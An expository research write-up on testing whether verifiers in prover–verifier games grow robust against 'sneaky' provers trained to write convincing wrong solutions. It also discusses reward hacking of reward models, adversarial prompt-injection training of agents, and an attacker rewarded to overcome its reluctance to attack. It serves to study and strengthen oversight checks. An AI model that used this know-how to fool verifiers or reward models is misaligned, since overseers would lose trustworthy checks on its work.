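Because one language model plays both roles in the 2024 algorithm, every update for one role changes the weights that the other role uses. Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful role's accuracy rose for most of each round and fell near the end, when the sneaky role was learning to give wrong answers. They suggest the shared weights as a possible reason.

A better verifier could also give the helpful role a clearer signal to answer correctly, and the resulting updates may make the sneaky role slower to start answering wrongly. The sneaky prover would then need more training steps in later rounds even if the verifier were no harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues recognised this problem and ran further attacks with provers that had only the sneaky role.

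Interference between the roles shows up in the logs as the two provers' accuracy curves moving together. If the sneaky prover's accuracy rises along with the helpful prover's, or the helpful prover's falls as the sneaky prover learns to give wrong answers, training for the two roles is probably changing the same weights.

The helpful and sneaky roles can write differently even though they share a network. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by saving the prover every 400 steps and training a small classifier for each saved copy to tell the roles apart. They scored each classifier by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The score rose close to 1 in the first round and stayed near 0.5 throughout the last.

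If a sneaky prover's style gives it away, it is a weak adversary in the next round, however subtle its errors. Kirchner and colleagues tried a simpler reward that left the roles easy to separate, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. They suspect that the separation held the verifier back, but they did not test this directly and say that poorly chosen settings could also explain the result.

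A classifier score near 0.5 has two possible explanations. The sneaky prover may have learned to imitate the helpful one so well that their solutions differ only in the mathematics, which is the outcome researchers want. Or it may have barely changed and still be writing mostly correct solutions, as the helpful prover does. The sneaky prover's accuracy distinguishes these cases. If it is wrong on 95% of problems, it has learned to imitate the helpful prover. If it is wrong on only 30%, it has not yet learned to write incorrect solutions consistently.

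Both can also occur in the same round. In the 2024 experiment, the sneaky prover took longer to become inaccurate in later rounds, so some of the low scores in the last round may come from before it became inaccurate.

### Carrying weights between rounds

Kirchner and colleagues restart both models from their original weights in every round. Red-teaming systems commonly keep training the same attacker, which saves computation but allows damage to the attacker to build up.

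One way a sneaky prover gets weaker is by forgetting. Its reward depends only on the current verifier, so nothing preserves a trick that has stopped working. Cartlidge gives this as a reason why coevolving populations cycle, since individuals score only against present opponents and can lose abilities that beat earlier ones.

Simione and Nolfi describe how such a cycle arises. Suppose one population uses strategy A, which beats strategy B in the other. The second population switches to C, which beats A, and the first answers with D, which beats C. If B happens to beat D, the second population returns to B, the first returns to A, and the cycle starts again. A sneaky prover in such a cycle would do badly against some earlier verifiers and well against others, so its fooling rate would tend to rise and fall over the rounds instead of declining steadily. The 2024 algorithm keeps old solutions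 in the verifier's training data partly to stop the verifier from forgetting, but the prover has no equivalent.

A prover can also lose mathematical skill. After many rounds of earning reward for wrong answers, it may become worse at finding right ones. A subtle error requires an otherwise sound solution, so a prover that can no longer set up the problem correctly will make mistakes throughout, and the verifier will catch more of them.

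Loss of plasticity is a separate problem. A neural network that has trained for a long time on one objective sometimes learns a new one more slowly than a fresh network would. A prover with this problem would improve its scores more slowly from the first steps of each round. A better verifier can produce the same slow climb, so the score curve alone does not identify the cause. If the old prover's weights were the cause, a fresh copy of the original prover would improve faster when trained against the same verifier for the same number of steps.

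A prover that has collapsed onto one trick also has a harder time escaping it when the weights carry over. If more than 80% of its output at the start of the round uses a trick the verifier now rejects, it will rarely try anything else, whereas a restarted prover begins with its original variety.

### Reluctance to write wrong answers

Companies train most language models to be accurate and to refuse harmful requests, and both kinds of training make a model worse at being a sneaky prover. It may give the right answer despite its instructions, or point out its own mistake.

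The sneaky prompt in the 2024 experiment seems designed to avoid this. It tells the model that the flaw will help the user understand the problem better, forbids pointing the flaw out, and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or doesn't change the answer.

Reluctance is well documented in attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that models trained to reason before answering often recognised that their task was adversarial and censored themselves. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that stayed committed to the attack. This reward was near zero when training began, but after about ten steps the attacker had largely overcome its reluctance. Its success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from roughly zero to 79% on one benchmark and 71% on another.

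A sneaky prover that agrees to write wrong solutions may still write poor ones, because willingness alone does not make a model a good attacker. The same study tested models whose refusals other researchers had already removed. One of them, based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, succeeded in only 14% of single-message attacks, while a model of similar size trained as an attacker succeeded in about 70%.

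If the sneaky prover starts every round from the same weights, its reluctance should be about equally strong each time. Reluctance can make the fooling rate low from the beginning, but it doesn't explain a fall over the rounds unless something else changes, such as a shorter training budget that leaves less time to overcome it. However, when one model is both attacker and defender, as in the self-play system of Liu and colleagues, updates that teach the defender to refuse harmful requests also change the attacker and could make it more reluctant as training goes on.

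Reluctance is one of the easier causes to spot. The sneaky prover's accuracy stays high, and its solutions contain refusals, warnings or corrections. The verifier may still accept the same share of its wrong solutions, but the fooling rate is low because the prover writes few of them.

### Verifiers that make their attackers weak

Sometimes the defender's own training disables the attack used to train it. The classic case comes from image recognition. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. The cheapest attack changes the image x in a single jump,

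x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L),

where L is the classifier's loss on the correct label and ∇L gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises that loss fastest. The attack moves every pixel in that direction by the full permitted amount, ε.

The jump works well only if the loss keeps rising all the way. Training can reach a degenerate solution, in which the loss rises near the original image and then drops back. Suppose ε is 8 units and the loss is 0.1 at the original image, 5 at a distance of 4 units and 0.1 again at 8 units. The single jump lands at 8 units, where the classifier is right. An attack that moves 2 units at a time and recalculates the direction after each move ends up around 4 units, where the classifier is badly wrong.

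Researchers call the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. Within a short stretch of training, the classifier's accuracy rises against the one-jump attack and collapses against the step-by-step attack. Anyone who tested only with the training attack would think the classifier had become robust. The problem was well known by 2020, and the usual way to detect it is to test with a stronger attack during training.

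A sneaky prover learns by trial and error and does not compute these directions, so the image result does not carry over exactly. But its progress also depends on how the verifier's scores differ from one answer to another. A verifier might give the same low score to all common mistakes and a high score to one unusual kind. A prover that began with common mistakes would find that none scored better than another and never discover the unusual kind. Its fooling rate would be close to zero even though the verifier still had a serious weakness.

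This case complicates the two counterfactual tests. The resulting prover has learned almost nothing, so it would also do badly against the round 1 verifier and would look like a degraded adversary. But the new verifier's scores caused the weakness, and the same training procedure would still produce a strong prover against the round 1 verifier.

A verifier that accepts bad solutions too easily can also make the prover worse. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the solutions degenerated in the first round. In one problem, a man is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya, and the correct answer is his age, 45. The prover wrote many sentences about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations", began to treat the ages as amounts of money, and concluded that the man had paid 385 dollars.

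This prover had lost the ability to write a plausible solution because its reward did not require one. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that below some level of capability a verifier may be unable to check the work at all. A verifier the same size as the prover also led to degenerate solutions, so the problem is not confined to very small verifiers.

Degenerate solutions are also poor training data for the next verifier. A drop in the helpful prover's accuracy is one warning sign in the logs. The quickest check is to read a sample of the solutions.

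## Restarting the prover each round and counting steps to a successful attack

Starting each round with a fresh copy of the sneaky prover keeps damage from earlier rounds from carrying over. Kirchner and colleagues restarted both models each round and changed only the verifier's data mixture, so the provers that attacked the round 1 and round 4 verifiers started from the same model and used the same training recipe. If the round 4 prover did worse after the same number of steps, the cause must be the new verifier or random variation between training runs.

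Restarting the prover each round lets researchers use its training to measure the verifier. They can count the steps to exploit, which is the number of reinforcement-learning steps a fresh prover needs to meet a stated criterion for fooling the verifier. If the count rises over the rounds, later verifiers are harder for that prover to fool when it is trained in that way.

### What a restart removes

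| Cause of a weaker sneaky prover | Effect of restarting each round |
|---|---|
| Forgetting tricks from earlier rounds | Removed |
| Lost mathematical skill | Removed |
| Slower learning after long training | Removed |
| Collapse onto one trick | Does not carry over, but can recur within a round |
| Reluctance to write wrong answers | Remains, about equally strong in every round |
| Too few training steps | Remains |
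| No useful reward because nearly every attempt fails | Remains |
| Two roles in one network | Remains |
| A verifier whose scores hide its weaknesses | Remains |

The remaining causes of a weak prover all act within a single round, and a new verifier can make several of them worse. For example, a verifier whose scores don't reveal its weaknesses will stall a fresh prover as easily as an old one. A restart therefore shows that the verifier caused the prover's weakness, but not that the verifier became sounder.

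Without restarts, even that much is uncertain. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trained a generator to corrupt single steps of correct maths solutions and a reward model to catch the corrupted steps. Training alternated between the two every five updates, and neither was reset. Half of the reward model's training examples were errors from current and past generators, which helped it keep catching older kinds of error. The generator had no such protection against forgetting, only a penalty for straying from its initial behaviour and a bonus for unpredictable output.

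A fall in that generator's success rate would therefore be ambiguous. Juneja and colleagues instead judged the reward model by using it to guide other models as they solved problems. Those models were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than when guided by the strongest competing reward model.

Restarting also has a drawback, because provers that start from identical weights probably share stylistic habits. If the verifier learned to recognise those habits, successful attacks would take more steps even though the verifier was no better at checking mathematics. Starting some provers from a different model would reveal this.

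### Attackers that play only the sneaky role

Because the two roles shared a network, Kirchner and colleagues could not be sure that the sneaky prover's longer search in later rounds reflected a better verifier. So they trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role against verifiers from five rounds, numbered 0 to 4. They gave each attacker at most 8,000 steps and tried three rewards.

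| Reward | What the attacker earned | When the attack counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward from training | Score relative to the batch average if that was positive and the answer wrong; a penalty otherwise | 95% of answers were wrong, and the wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round |
| Simpler reward | The verifier's score if the answer was wrong; −2 if it was correct | Same as above |
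| Score only | The verifier's score, whatever the answer | Fewer than 20% of answers were correct |

The attacks took more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. Except in round 0, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Attackers that used the main reward or the score alone could still exploit verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4.

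The increase remained when the attackers had no helpful role to learn, so interference between the roles can't be the whole explanation. The results under the two rewards that differed from the training reward also suggest that the verifiers had not merely adapted to one reward formula. In this experiment, the prover trained for a fixed 4,000 steps in each round, so the attackers could train for up to twice as long as the provers whose solutions the verifiers had trained on.

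Kirchner and colleagues call these tests "far from complete" and cautiously interpret the results as a general rise in the computation needed to train a prover that fools the verifier. All three attackers used reinforcement learning on the verifier's score, so the tests don't cover attackers that work differently.

### Balanced best-of-n

Another test in the 2024 paper does not need an attacker. The verifier scores n solutions to the same problem, and the researchers check whether the highest-scoring one is correct. A prover that solves more problems would do better on this test even with a useless verifier, so Kirchner and colleagues balanced the solutions. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions to each test problem from each round's helpful prover and, for each n, combined n/2 correct solutions with n/2 wrong ones. A verifier that guesses gets 50% at every n.

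When n is 2, the result is the chance that a correct solution outscores a wrong one. Larger values reveal rarer mistakes. Suppose that a verifier ranks 99% of wrong solutions below every correct one, but ranks the remaining 1% above them all. Its accuracy would be

0.99^(n/2),

which is 99% when n is 2, but 73% when n is 64 and 53% when n is 128. A few badly overrated solutions hardly affect an average, but they matter a great deal when a system searches for the highest-scoring answer.

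Kirchner and colleagues found that accuracy on this test rose over the rounds, but they tested each verifier only on solutions from the helpful prover of its own round. Training is meant to make these solutions easier to check, so later verifiers may have had an easier test. Testing every verifier on the same stored solutions would remove this doubt.

The wrong solutions in this test were also honest mistakes, because the helpful prover was trying to be correct. The result is evidence that the verifier can tell good solutions from bad ones in ordinary use, which is a weaker claim than soundness.

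### When the count does not rise

The number of steps to exploit can also fall. When Kirchner and colleagues trained with the simpler reward and a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, the number fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5. They suspect the two roles' easily distinguished styles held the verifier back, although it may just have needed more rounds.

This failure makes the rise in the main runs more convincing. If repeating the procedure raised the count regardless of what the verifier learned, the count should have risen here too.

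The results were less reassuring for verifiers trained against a prover rewarded only for the verifier's score. These generally lasted longer against that kind of prover as the rounds went on, although one verifier size got worse at some points. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked some of them using the main and simpler rewards, robustness rose in some cases but not in others.

The verifiers' accuracy on the balanced best-of-n test did increase. A verifier can therefore rank ordinary solutions better, and last longer against the kind of attacker it trained with, without becoming reliably harder for another kind of attacker to fool.

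### A bar that moves

For two of the three attackers, success meant matching the average score of the helpful prover's correct solutions. But the helpful prover also learns to be convincing, so that average can change between rounds.

Suppose the sneaky prover's wrong solutions start with an average score of −1 and gain one point every 1,000 steps in both round 1 and round 4. In round 1, the helpful prover's correct solutions average 2, so the sneaky prover catches up after 3,000 steps. In round 4, the correct solutions average 4, so it needs 5,000 steps. The verifier treats wrong solutions the same way in both rounds, so the step count rises only because the helpful prover has become more convincing.

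This could still improve the system as a whole, since a verifier can be stricter when correct solutions are clearer. To see how much the verifier itself contributed, researchers could have every verifier score the same set of correct solutions and use each verifier's scores to set its acceptance threshold.

The criterion also combines two events that may happen at different times. A sneaky prover might write convincing wrong solutions after 2,000 steps but need another 3,000 before 95% of its answers are wrong. Recording the two times separately would show which had increased.

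The attacker rewarded for score alone avoids the moving bar, but it counts as successful once its accuracy falls below 20%, which can happen without fooling anyone. In a different experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for correct answers, and its accuracy dropped sharply at 8,000 steps because its solutions had reached the maximum length. An attacker that failed this way would count as successful unless the researchers also checked that its wrong solutions scored well.

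*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge outside the game, which can provide a steadier standard. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses during training, so it can be fooled much as a verifier can. Bukharin and colleagues regard the time a model takes to start exploiting the reward model, or "reward hacking", as the only known reliable measure of the reward model's robustness.

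In one experiment, they treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then trained chatbots against the smaller models and used the large one, which this training did not change, to detect when quality started to fall. In a more realistic test with other language models as judges, chatbots kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps when the reward model had trained on adversarial examples.

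### Runs that reach the cap

An attacker that has not succeeded after 8,000 steps might succeed at 8,100, at a million, or never. Statisticians call this result censored because it gives only a lower bound on the number of steps needed, so it has to be analyzed differently from an exact count.

For example, five attacks on a round 1 verifier might succeed after 2,000, 3,000, 3,500, 5,000 and 6,000 steps, an average of 3,900. Against the round 3 verifier, three attacks succeed after 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 steps, and two reach the 8,000-step cap without succeeding. The round 3 average is 6,000 if the failed attacks are left out and 6,800 if they are counted as 8,000. Both are too low, because the failed attacks would have needed more than 8,000 steps. The median is 7,000 however long the failed attacks would have taken. If more than half of the attacks reach the cap, the median is unknown too.

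In the 2024 results, no attack succeeded from round 1 onwards against the larger verifiers, which had a hundredth of the prover's compute. Their step counts are therefore censored and cannot show whether the round 4 verifier was better than the round 1 verifier. They show improvement only from round 0, when the verifier had trained solely on the base prover's solutions, to round 1, when it had also trained on solutions from a trained adversary.

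The cap can also determine when training ends. Bukharin and colleagues retrained their reward model from scratch each round and stopped after two rounds, when their attacks no longer succeeded. A longer attack or one with a different reward might have succeeded against the final model, though more rounds of the same attack probably would not have helped.

### A mixture chosen because robustness rose

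For verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute, Kirchner and colleagues chose how much data to mix in from each earlier round according to whether robustness rose across rounds during training. A rise in the number of steps to a successful attack therefore reflects both how they chose the mixture and the effect of training on it.

How much this matters depends on how many mixtures they tried and how noisy the counts were. If the counts in three rounds were pure noise, they would rise every round one time in six. Someone who tried ten mixtures would then have an 84% chance of finding at least one that appeared to work. With five rounds, the chance of a rising sequence is one in 120, and ten tries would produce at least one about 8% of the time. A looser standard, such as the last count being higher than the first, would be much easier to meet by chance.

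The results for other verifier sizes are better evidence, because Kirchner and colleagues reused the same mixture for them without tuning it again. Larger verifiers still became more robust, at least between round 0 and round 1. They also reused the mixture for the simpler reward, so the uneven counts under that reward may partly reflect a mixture tuned for a different one. A replication could avoid the problem by fixing the mixture in advance, or by tuning it on one set of training runs and reporting the counts from another.

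### Longer searches and fewer exploits

A verifier can take longer to exploit without having fewer weaknesses. Suppose a fresh prover writes a wrong solution that convinces the old verifier once in every 1,000 attempts, but one that convinces the new verifier only once in every 10,000. Reinforcement learning can't make such solutions more common until the prover has written one, so finding the first takes about ten times as many attempts against the new verifier. After that, they quickly become more common, and the new verifier may end up accepting as many wrong solutions as the old one did.

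Let F(B) be the highest false-acceptance rate that a given kind of attacker can reach against a verifier in B steps. A verifier has improved if, with completeness held fixed, F(B) has fallen for a stated B. Steps to exploit is the value of B at which the attacker first meets the success criterion, and it doesn't measure how F(B) changes at larger B.

| Training steps (B) | False acceptances, old verifier | False acceptances, new verifier |
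|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 90% |

In this invented example, if success means that the verifier accepts half of the wrong solutions, the prover needs 6,000 steps to succeed against the new verifier and 4,000 against the old one. The new verifier is better for a developer who will train a model against it for 4,000 steps, but worse for one who will train for 8,000. Plotting the false-acceptance rate after different numbers of training steps would show where the new verifier stops being better.

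The count also depends on how well the attacker searches. Bukharin and colleagues trained a model only to raise a reward model's score, and it produced successful attacks on only about 8% of prompts, even after three times as many steps as gave the best results. Their purpose-built attacker, which sought responses that one reward model rated highly and another rated poorly, succeeded on 99% to 100%. An ordinary attacker's failure, even after a lot of training, is therefore weak evidence of how many weaknesses remain.

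Some researchers instead measure how far a model moves from its starting point during training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that chatbots drifted less when their reward models had gone through adversarial training, and concludes that these reward models were harder to exploit. Small drift alone wouldn't show this, because a model that isn't learning also stays close to its starting point. But another language model tended to prefer these chatbots' responses, so the chatbots had evidently learned something useful.

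### The decoupled game of 2026

Kim and Lee's decoupled game is a partial replication with openly available models. They used Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat as both the fixed solver and the translator that rewrites the solver's solutions, and Alibaba's smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They restarted the translator and verifier from their base weights in each round.

In its faithful role, the translator keeps the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The sneaky reward is −2 if the answer is correct or the score is no higher than the group average. Otherwise, the reward is the score minus the group average, divided by the spread.

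These choices prevent some failures that can affect the 2024 algorithm. The sneaky translator can never earn more by answering correctly. Dividing by the spread also keeps the reward from shrinking when the verifier scores all solutions nearly the same, although the differences this magnifies may be meaningless.

Kim and Lee found that the sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1 to find convincing wrong solutions, and concluded that the verifier had become more robust. The extra steps could not have come from forgetting or accumulated damage, because the translator restarted each round. It also had the true answer, so it could not have been delayed by working out which answer was wrong.

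The comparison covers only one change of verifier. In round 1, the translator attacked a verifier that had trained on solutions from untrained translators. In round 2, two-thirds of the verifier's training mixture came from the translators of round 1. The extra steps are good evidence that a verifier benefits from seeing solutions by a trained adversary, much like the improvement from round 0 to round 1 in the 2024 experiment. They don't show that the verifier keeps improving. Kim and Lee ran eight rounds but plotted the scores for only the first two.

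One translator played both roles, and Kim and Lee did not train separate sneaky-only attackers, so interference between the roles could account for part of the delay. Their use of rank-1 LoRA may have increased the interference, since it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a very small set of additional ones, which both roles had to share.

A round ended early when the sneaky translator's average score passed the faithful translator's on problems that the solver had answered correctly, so this bar could also move. The faithful translator was trying to convince the verifier too, so the bar could change with how convincingly it wrote. Changes in its accuracy could hardly affect the bar, because its answers matched the solver's on 99.8% of test problems.

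The attacker knew the right answer, which a deployed model usually would not, so a verifier that withstands this attacker would probably also withstand an uninformed one with the same training. But the attacker made at most eight passes through the training data per round, so the result does not cover a model trained for much longer.

Kim and Lee also reproduced the ordinary game, in which one prover both solves the problem and writes the solution. They gave the sneaky prover the true answer here too, because training was otherwise too slow. In round 4, the sneaky prover had not reached the helpful prover's score after eight passes through the data, so they stopped training.

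According to OpenAI's account of the method, training should end with the attacker failing to fool the verifier, as happened here. But we know only that the attacker failed within the training it had, and the same prover also had to play the helpful role. The run was far from an ideal game in other respects too, since the helpful prover solved only 22.3% of test problems, compared with 57.0% for the separately trained solver. Training a fresh sneaky-only attacker against the round 4 verifier for several times as long would show whether the verifier had become hard to fool or the original attacker had needed more training.

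## Testing the verifier against sneaky provers from earlier rounds

Counting the training steps needed to exploit a verifier requires training a new attacker, so the result depends on how well that attacker learns. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving the sneaky prover after every round and testing the saved provers against later verifiers. A saved prover never changes, so if the round 4 verifier accepts fewer of its wrong solutions than the round 1 verifier did, the difference must come from the verifiers.

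### Running the test

The test needs problems that neither model has trained on. Kirchner and colleagues gave half of their training problems to the prover and half to the verifier, so the test would need a third set. The saved prover writes new solutions to these problems, a program finds the solutions with wrong answers, and every verifier scores those same solutions.

Researchers again set each verifier's acceptance threshold so that it accepts the same share, say 95%, of one common set of correct solutions.

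Suppose the saved round 1 prover gets 900 of 1,000 test problems wrong. The round 1 verifier accepts 450 of the wrong solutions and the round 4 verifier accepts 180, so the false-acceptance rate falls from 50% to 20%. A change in how subtle the errors are can't explain the fall, because both verifiers scored the same solutions.

But the fall may overstate the improvement, because the round 1 prover trained against the round 1 verifier and learned to exploit its particular mistakes. Another verifier would probably make somewhat different mistakes and accept fewer of these solutions, even if it was no better overall. Attackers often specialise in this way. In *Digital Red Queen*, 294 Core War programs were each evolved against a different human-written program. Each did well against few of the human-written programs, but together they beat or tied 96% of them.

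Researchers can check for this by training another round 1 verifier on the same data with a different random seed. If it accepts 300 of the 900 wrong solutions, or 33%, then 17 points of the 30-point drop would have occurred without any data from later rounds. Only the other 13 points would reflect what the verifier learned in those rounds.

### Old provers in the training data

A more serious weakness is that the round 4 verifier has already trained on solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. New test problems don't remove this overlap, because the old provers use the same tricks on them. Copies saved mid-round may not be new to the verifier either, since Kirchner and colleagues drew training data from every saved copy in the runs where the prover's reward was the verifier's score alone. Replay is therefore close to testing on training data, and the verifier may do well only because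 it has learned known tricks.

*CoDeL* (2026) concludes that a defender exhausts a fixed set of attacks almost immediately and learns little from it afterwards. The paper describes training an AI agent to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or email. When all the attacks came from a fixed public collection, their success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and reached zero by the end. Against an attacker that kept adapting, the rate took ten rounds to fall from 29.4% to 3.2%.

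A defender can also do well on known attacks and remain almost as vulnerable to others. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained agents only against prompt injections made from fixed templates. They then tested the agents on template attacks and on a trained attacker that could revise its injections after seeing the agent's responses. They tried two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO.

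| Agent | Template attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Trained on templates with PPO | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| Trained on templates with GRPO | 6.2% | 39.8% |

Both algorithms more than halved the success of template attacks. But with GRPO, the adaptive attacker did almost as well as before, so testing only with templates would have made the agent seem much safer than it was.

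The gap appears even against the current attacker. Tava trained the defender on pairs built from successful attacks, and in each of the last five rounds the defender scored perfectly on its most recent pairs. Yet in the last four rounds, 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attacks succeeded. The defender received only small updates, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

### Stored text, resampled provers and resumed training

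There are three ways to bring back an old prover, and they support different conclusions.

| Method | What the new verifier scores | What a low acceptance rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay stored text | Solutions saved in earlier rounds | The verifier rejects wrong solutions that it may have trained on |
| Resample the saved prover | New solutions from the unchanged prover | The verifier recognises the prover's tricks in new solutions |
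| Resume the saved prover's training | Solutions the prover has adapted to the new verifier | The old tricks do not quickly lead to new ones that work |

Replaying stored text takes the least compute because it doesn't require running the prover. But Kim and Lee store the outputs of every earlier round and train the next verifier on them, so replaying those outputs would test the verifier on its own training data. Researchers could set some text aside before training, but a stored sample may miss the prover's rare mistakes.

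Sampling a saved prover many times on each problem can uncover rare mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested their finished agent against four saved attackers, each of which made two attempts on 1,187 cases. One attempt per case succeeded 0.25% of the time, but at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 4.97% of cases. If every attempt had a 0.25% success rate, that figure would be at most 2%, so some of the other attempts must have succeeded more often, perhaps because they came from different saved attackers. Zhang and colleagues had used saved attackers to generate the agent's final training data, so the agent had probably trained on similar attacks and remained vulnerable to some of them.

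Resuming an old prover's training against the new verifier tests whether its tricks can be adapted. Suppose a fresh prover needs 5,000 training steps to fool the round 4 verifier, but the saved round 1 prover needs only 500 additional steps. In that case, the verifier has learned to reject the old tricks in their original form, but not close variations of them. If the old prover needs as many steps as a fresh one, its earlier training gives it no advantage against the new verifier.

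An old prover that fails after more training is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues froze their finished agent and resumed training a saved attacker against it. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59% in the runs where it had a chance to act. The agent may have been robust, but the attacker also had little to learn from. It earned 1 for a success and 0.05 for a failed attack in the right format, so nearly every attempt earned the same reward. The attacker was built on the same base model as the agent, and Zhang and colleagues say that attackers built on other models might expose weaknesses theirs missed.

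A saved prover may also fail because it has come to rely on one trick, in which case its failure is weak evidence of how the verifier would handle a different error. Testing against several saved provers, including copies from early in a round before their tricks had narrowed, would make this less likely.

### Finding out what the verifier has forgotten

Replay is better at detecting forgetting. The overlap with the training data makes evidence of forgetting more convincing, because the verifier has already trained on solutions like these. If the round 3 verifier accepts 10% of the round 1 prover's wrong solutions and the round 6 verifier accepts 35%, the later verifier has lost some of the earlier one's ability to catch them.

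In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon looked for the same pattern in simulated creatures that compete for control of a cube. They matched champions of two populations, taken from about every tenth generation, against one another. If a creature lost to an opponent that its ancestor had beaten, they counted this as a breakdown of progress. A breakdown may be brief, or it may permanently remove the ability to beat certain opponents.

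How much a verifier forgets probably depends on its data mixture. Kirchner and colleagues gave every earlier round an equal share. Kim and Lee doubled the weight with each round, so by round 7 the outputs of the round 1 translators make up less than 1% of the mixture and the newest outputs just over half. Doubling the weights lets the verifier concentrate on the latest tricks but makes it more likely to forget the oldest. Equal shares give it more practice on old tricks, but the share for the newest shrinks as rounds accumulate.

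Training against past opponents reduces cycling. When each new program in *Digital Red Queen* faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, rock–paper–scissors cycles among the programs fell by 77%. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they trained both attacker and defender against past opponents as well as current ones. Their agent completed 54.1% of its tasks safely under adaptive attack, compared with 51.7% without past opponents, although each figure comes from a single run.

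### Past opponents and all possible opponents

Coevolution researchers first used tests against old opponents to get around the Red Queen effect. In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed the "current individual versus ancestral opponents" (CIAO) plot. After a run ends, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from each earlier one. The results fill a triangular grid, with darker cells for bigger wins.

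If a population has improved steadily, its members beat older opponents by wider margins, so the shading changes smoothly across the grid. If the two populations are cycling, an individual may beat opponents from ten generations ago but lose to those from twenty, which produces diagonal bands.

Real plots are usually messier. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in published research. Eight showed steady progress, four showed no progress, and ten had a tartan pattern of irregular rectangles. None had regular bands. Their experiments with rock–paper–scissors showed that irregular cycling and random drift can both produce tartan, so the plot alone can't show which one occurred.

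Five rounds of prover–verifier training produce only ten pairings of a verifier with a prover from an earlier round, too few to reveal a cycle that takes several rounds to repeat. Researchers should therefore measure each pairing precisely rather than rely on the overall pattern.

Old opponents can also be used in training. Rosin and Belew introduced the "hall of fame", an archive of the best opponent from each generation, in a 1997 paper that tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. According to Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, individuals play both the current opponents and the archived ones, so a strong opponent stays in the test after its population changes. The verifier's data mixture serves much the same purpose by including data from old sneaky provers.

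In 1998, Nolfi and Floreano tested the hall of fame, an archive of past champions, on simulated predator and prey robots. Some robots competed against the best opponent of the previous generation, while others also faced the champions of earlier generations. Miconi and Channon report that the robots evolved with the archive were significantly better at beating their ancestors' opponents. But in some conditions, they lost to the robots evolved without it.

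Miconi and Channon conclude that progress against past opponents need not bring superiority over opponents in general. Simione and Nolfi's explanation is that an archive tends to contain only a few kinds of opponent, so individuals overfit to those and do poorly against others. Casas describes another possibility, which Nolfi and Floreano themselves raised, that beating current opponents matters less as the archive grows, and the pressure to find new strategies weakens.

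Both explanations could apply to a verifier trained on a growing mixture of old provers' solutions. It could do better on replay in every round while becoming easier for a new kind of attacker to fool. The 2024 experiment offers some evidence against this, since the separately trained attackers took more steps to fool later verifiers, but those attackers came from the same model family as the provers in the mixture. A language model may also be less likely than the small neural networks that controlled the robots to lose one defence while learning another, because it can learn far more distinct patterns.

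How results against old opponents are combined also matters. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) warns that counting wins against past champions can mislead, because a strategy with more wins may lose a direct contest to one with fewer. It uses a "dominance tournament" instead, in which a new champion becomes dominant only if it beats every earlier dominant strategy.

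Verifiers can't compete with one another directly, but a similar rule would accept a new verifier as better only if its false-acceptance rate fell against every saved prover. The average rate could fall even if the verifier became much worse against one prover. For example, if the rates against four saved provers changed from 20% each to 5%, 5%, 5% and 45%, the average would fall to 15%.

### Holding out some of the opponents

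Simione and Nolfi addressed this problem by keeping some opponents out of training and using them to judge the result. They had 80 predators and 80 prey. In each phase of 100 generations, ten members of one population evolved against only ten of the other, and the remaining 70 opponents served as a validation set.

At the end of the phase, the ten evolved individuals joined the 80 originals. All 90 were ranked by performance against all 80 opponents, and the best 80 survived. An individual that improved against its ten training opponents but got worse against the others would rank lower and tend to disappear.

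To encourage variety among the training opponents, Simione and Nolfi sorted the 80 opponents into ten groups according to which individuals did well against them, and took the strongest from each group. The final ranking gave more weight to success against strong opponents. A simpler version of the algorithm left out both features. For comparison, an ordinary coevolutionary algorithm evaluated every individual against all 80 opponents without holding any out.

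The ordinary algorithm produced no lasting progress. With held-out opponents, both populations kept improving against past opponents for most of the run, predators until generation 130,000 and prey until generation 140,000. Against opponents from the end of the run, the prey improved until generation 120,000, longer than the predators did.

Simione and Nolfi then matched the final robots from five runs of the full algorithm against the final robots from five runs of each of the other two. Both predators and prey from the full algorithm scored significantly higher against those opponents than against their own, and the difference was larger for opponents from the ordinary algorithm. These opponents had evolved in separate runs, so they had played no part in selecting the robots they faced.

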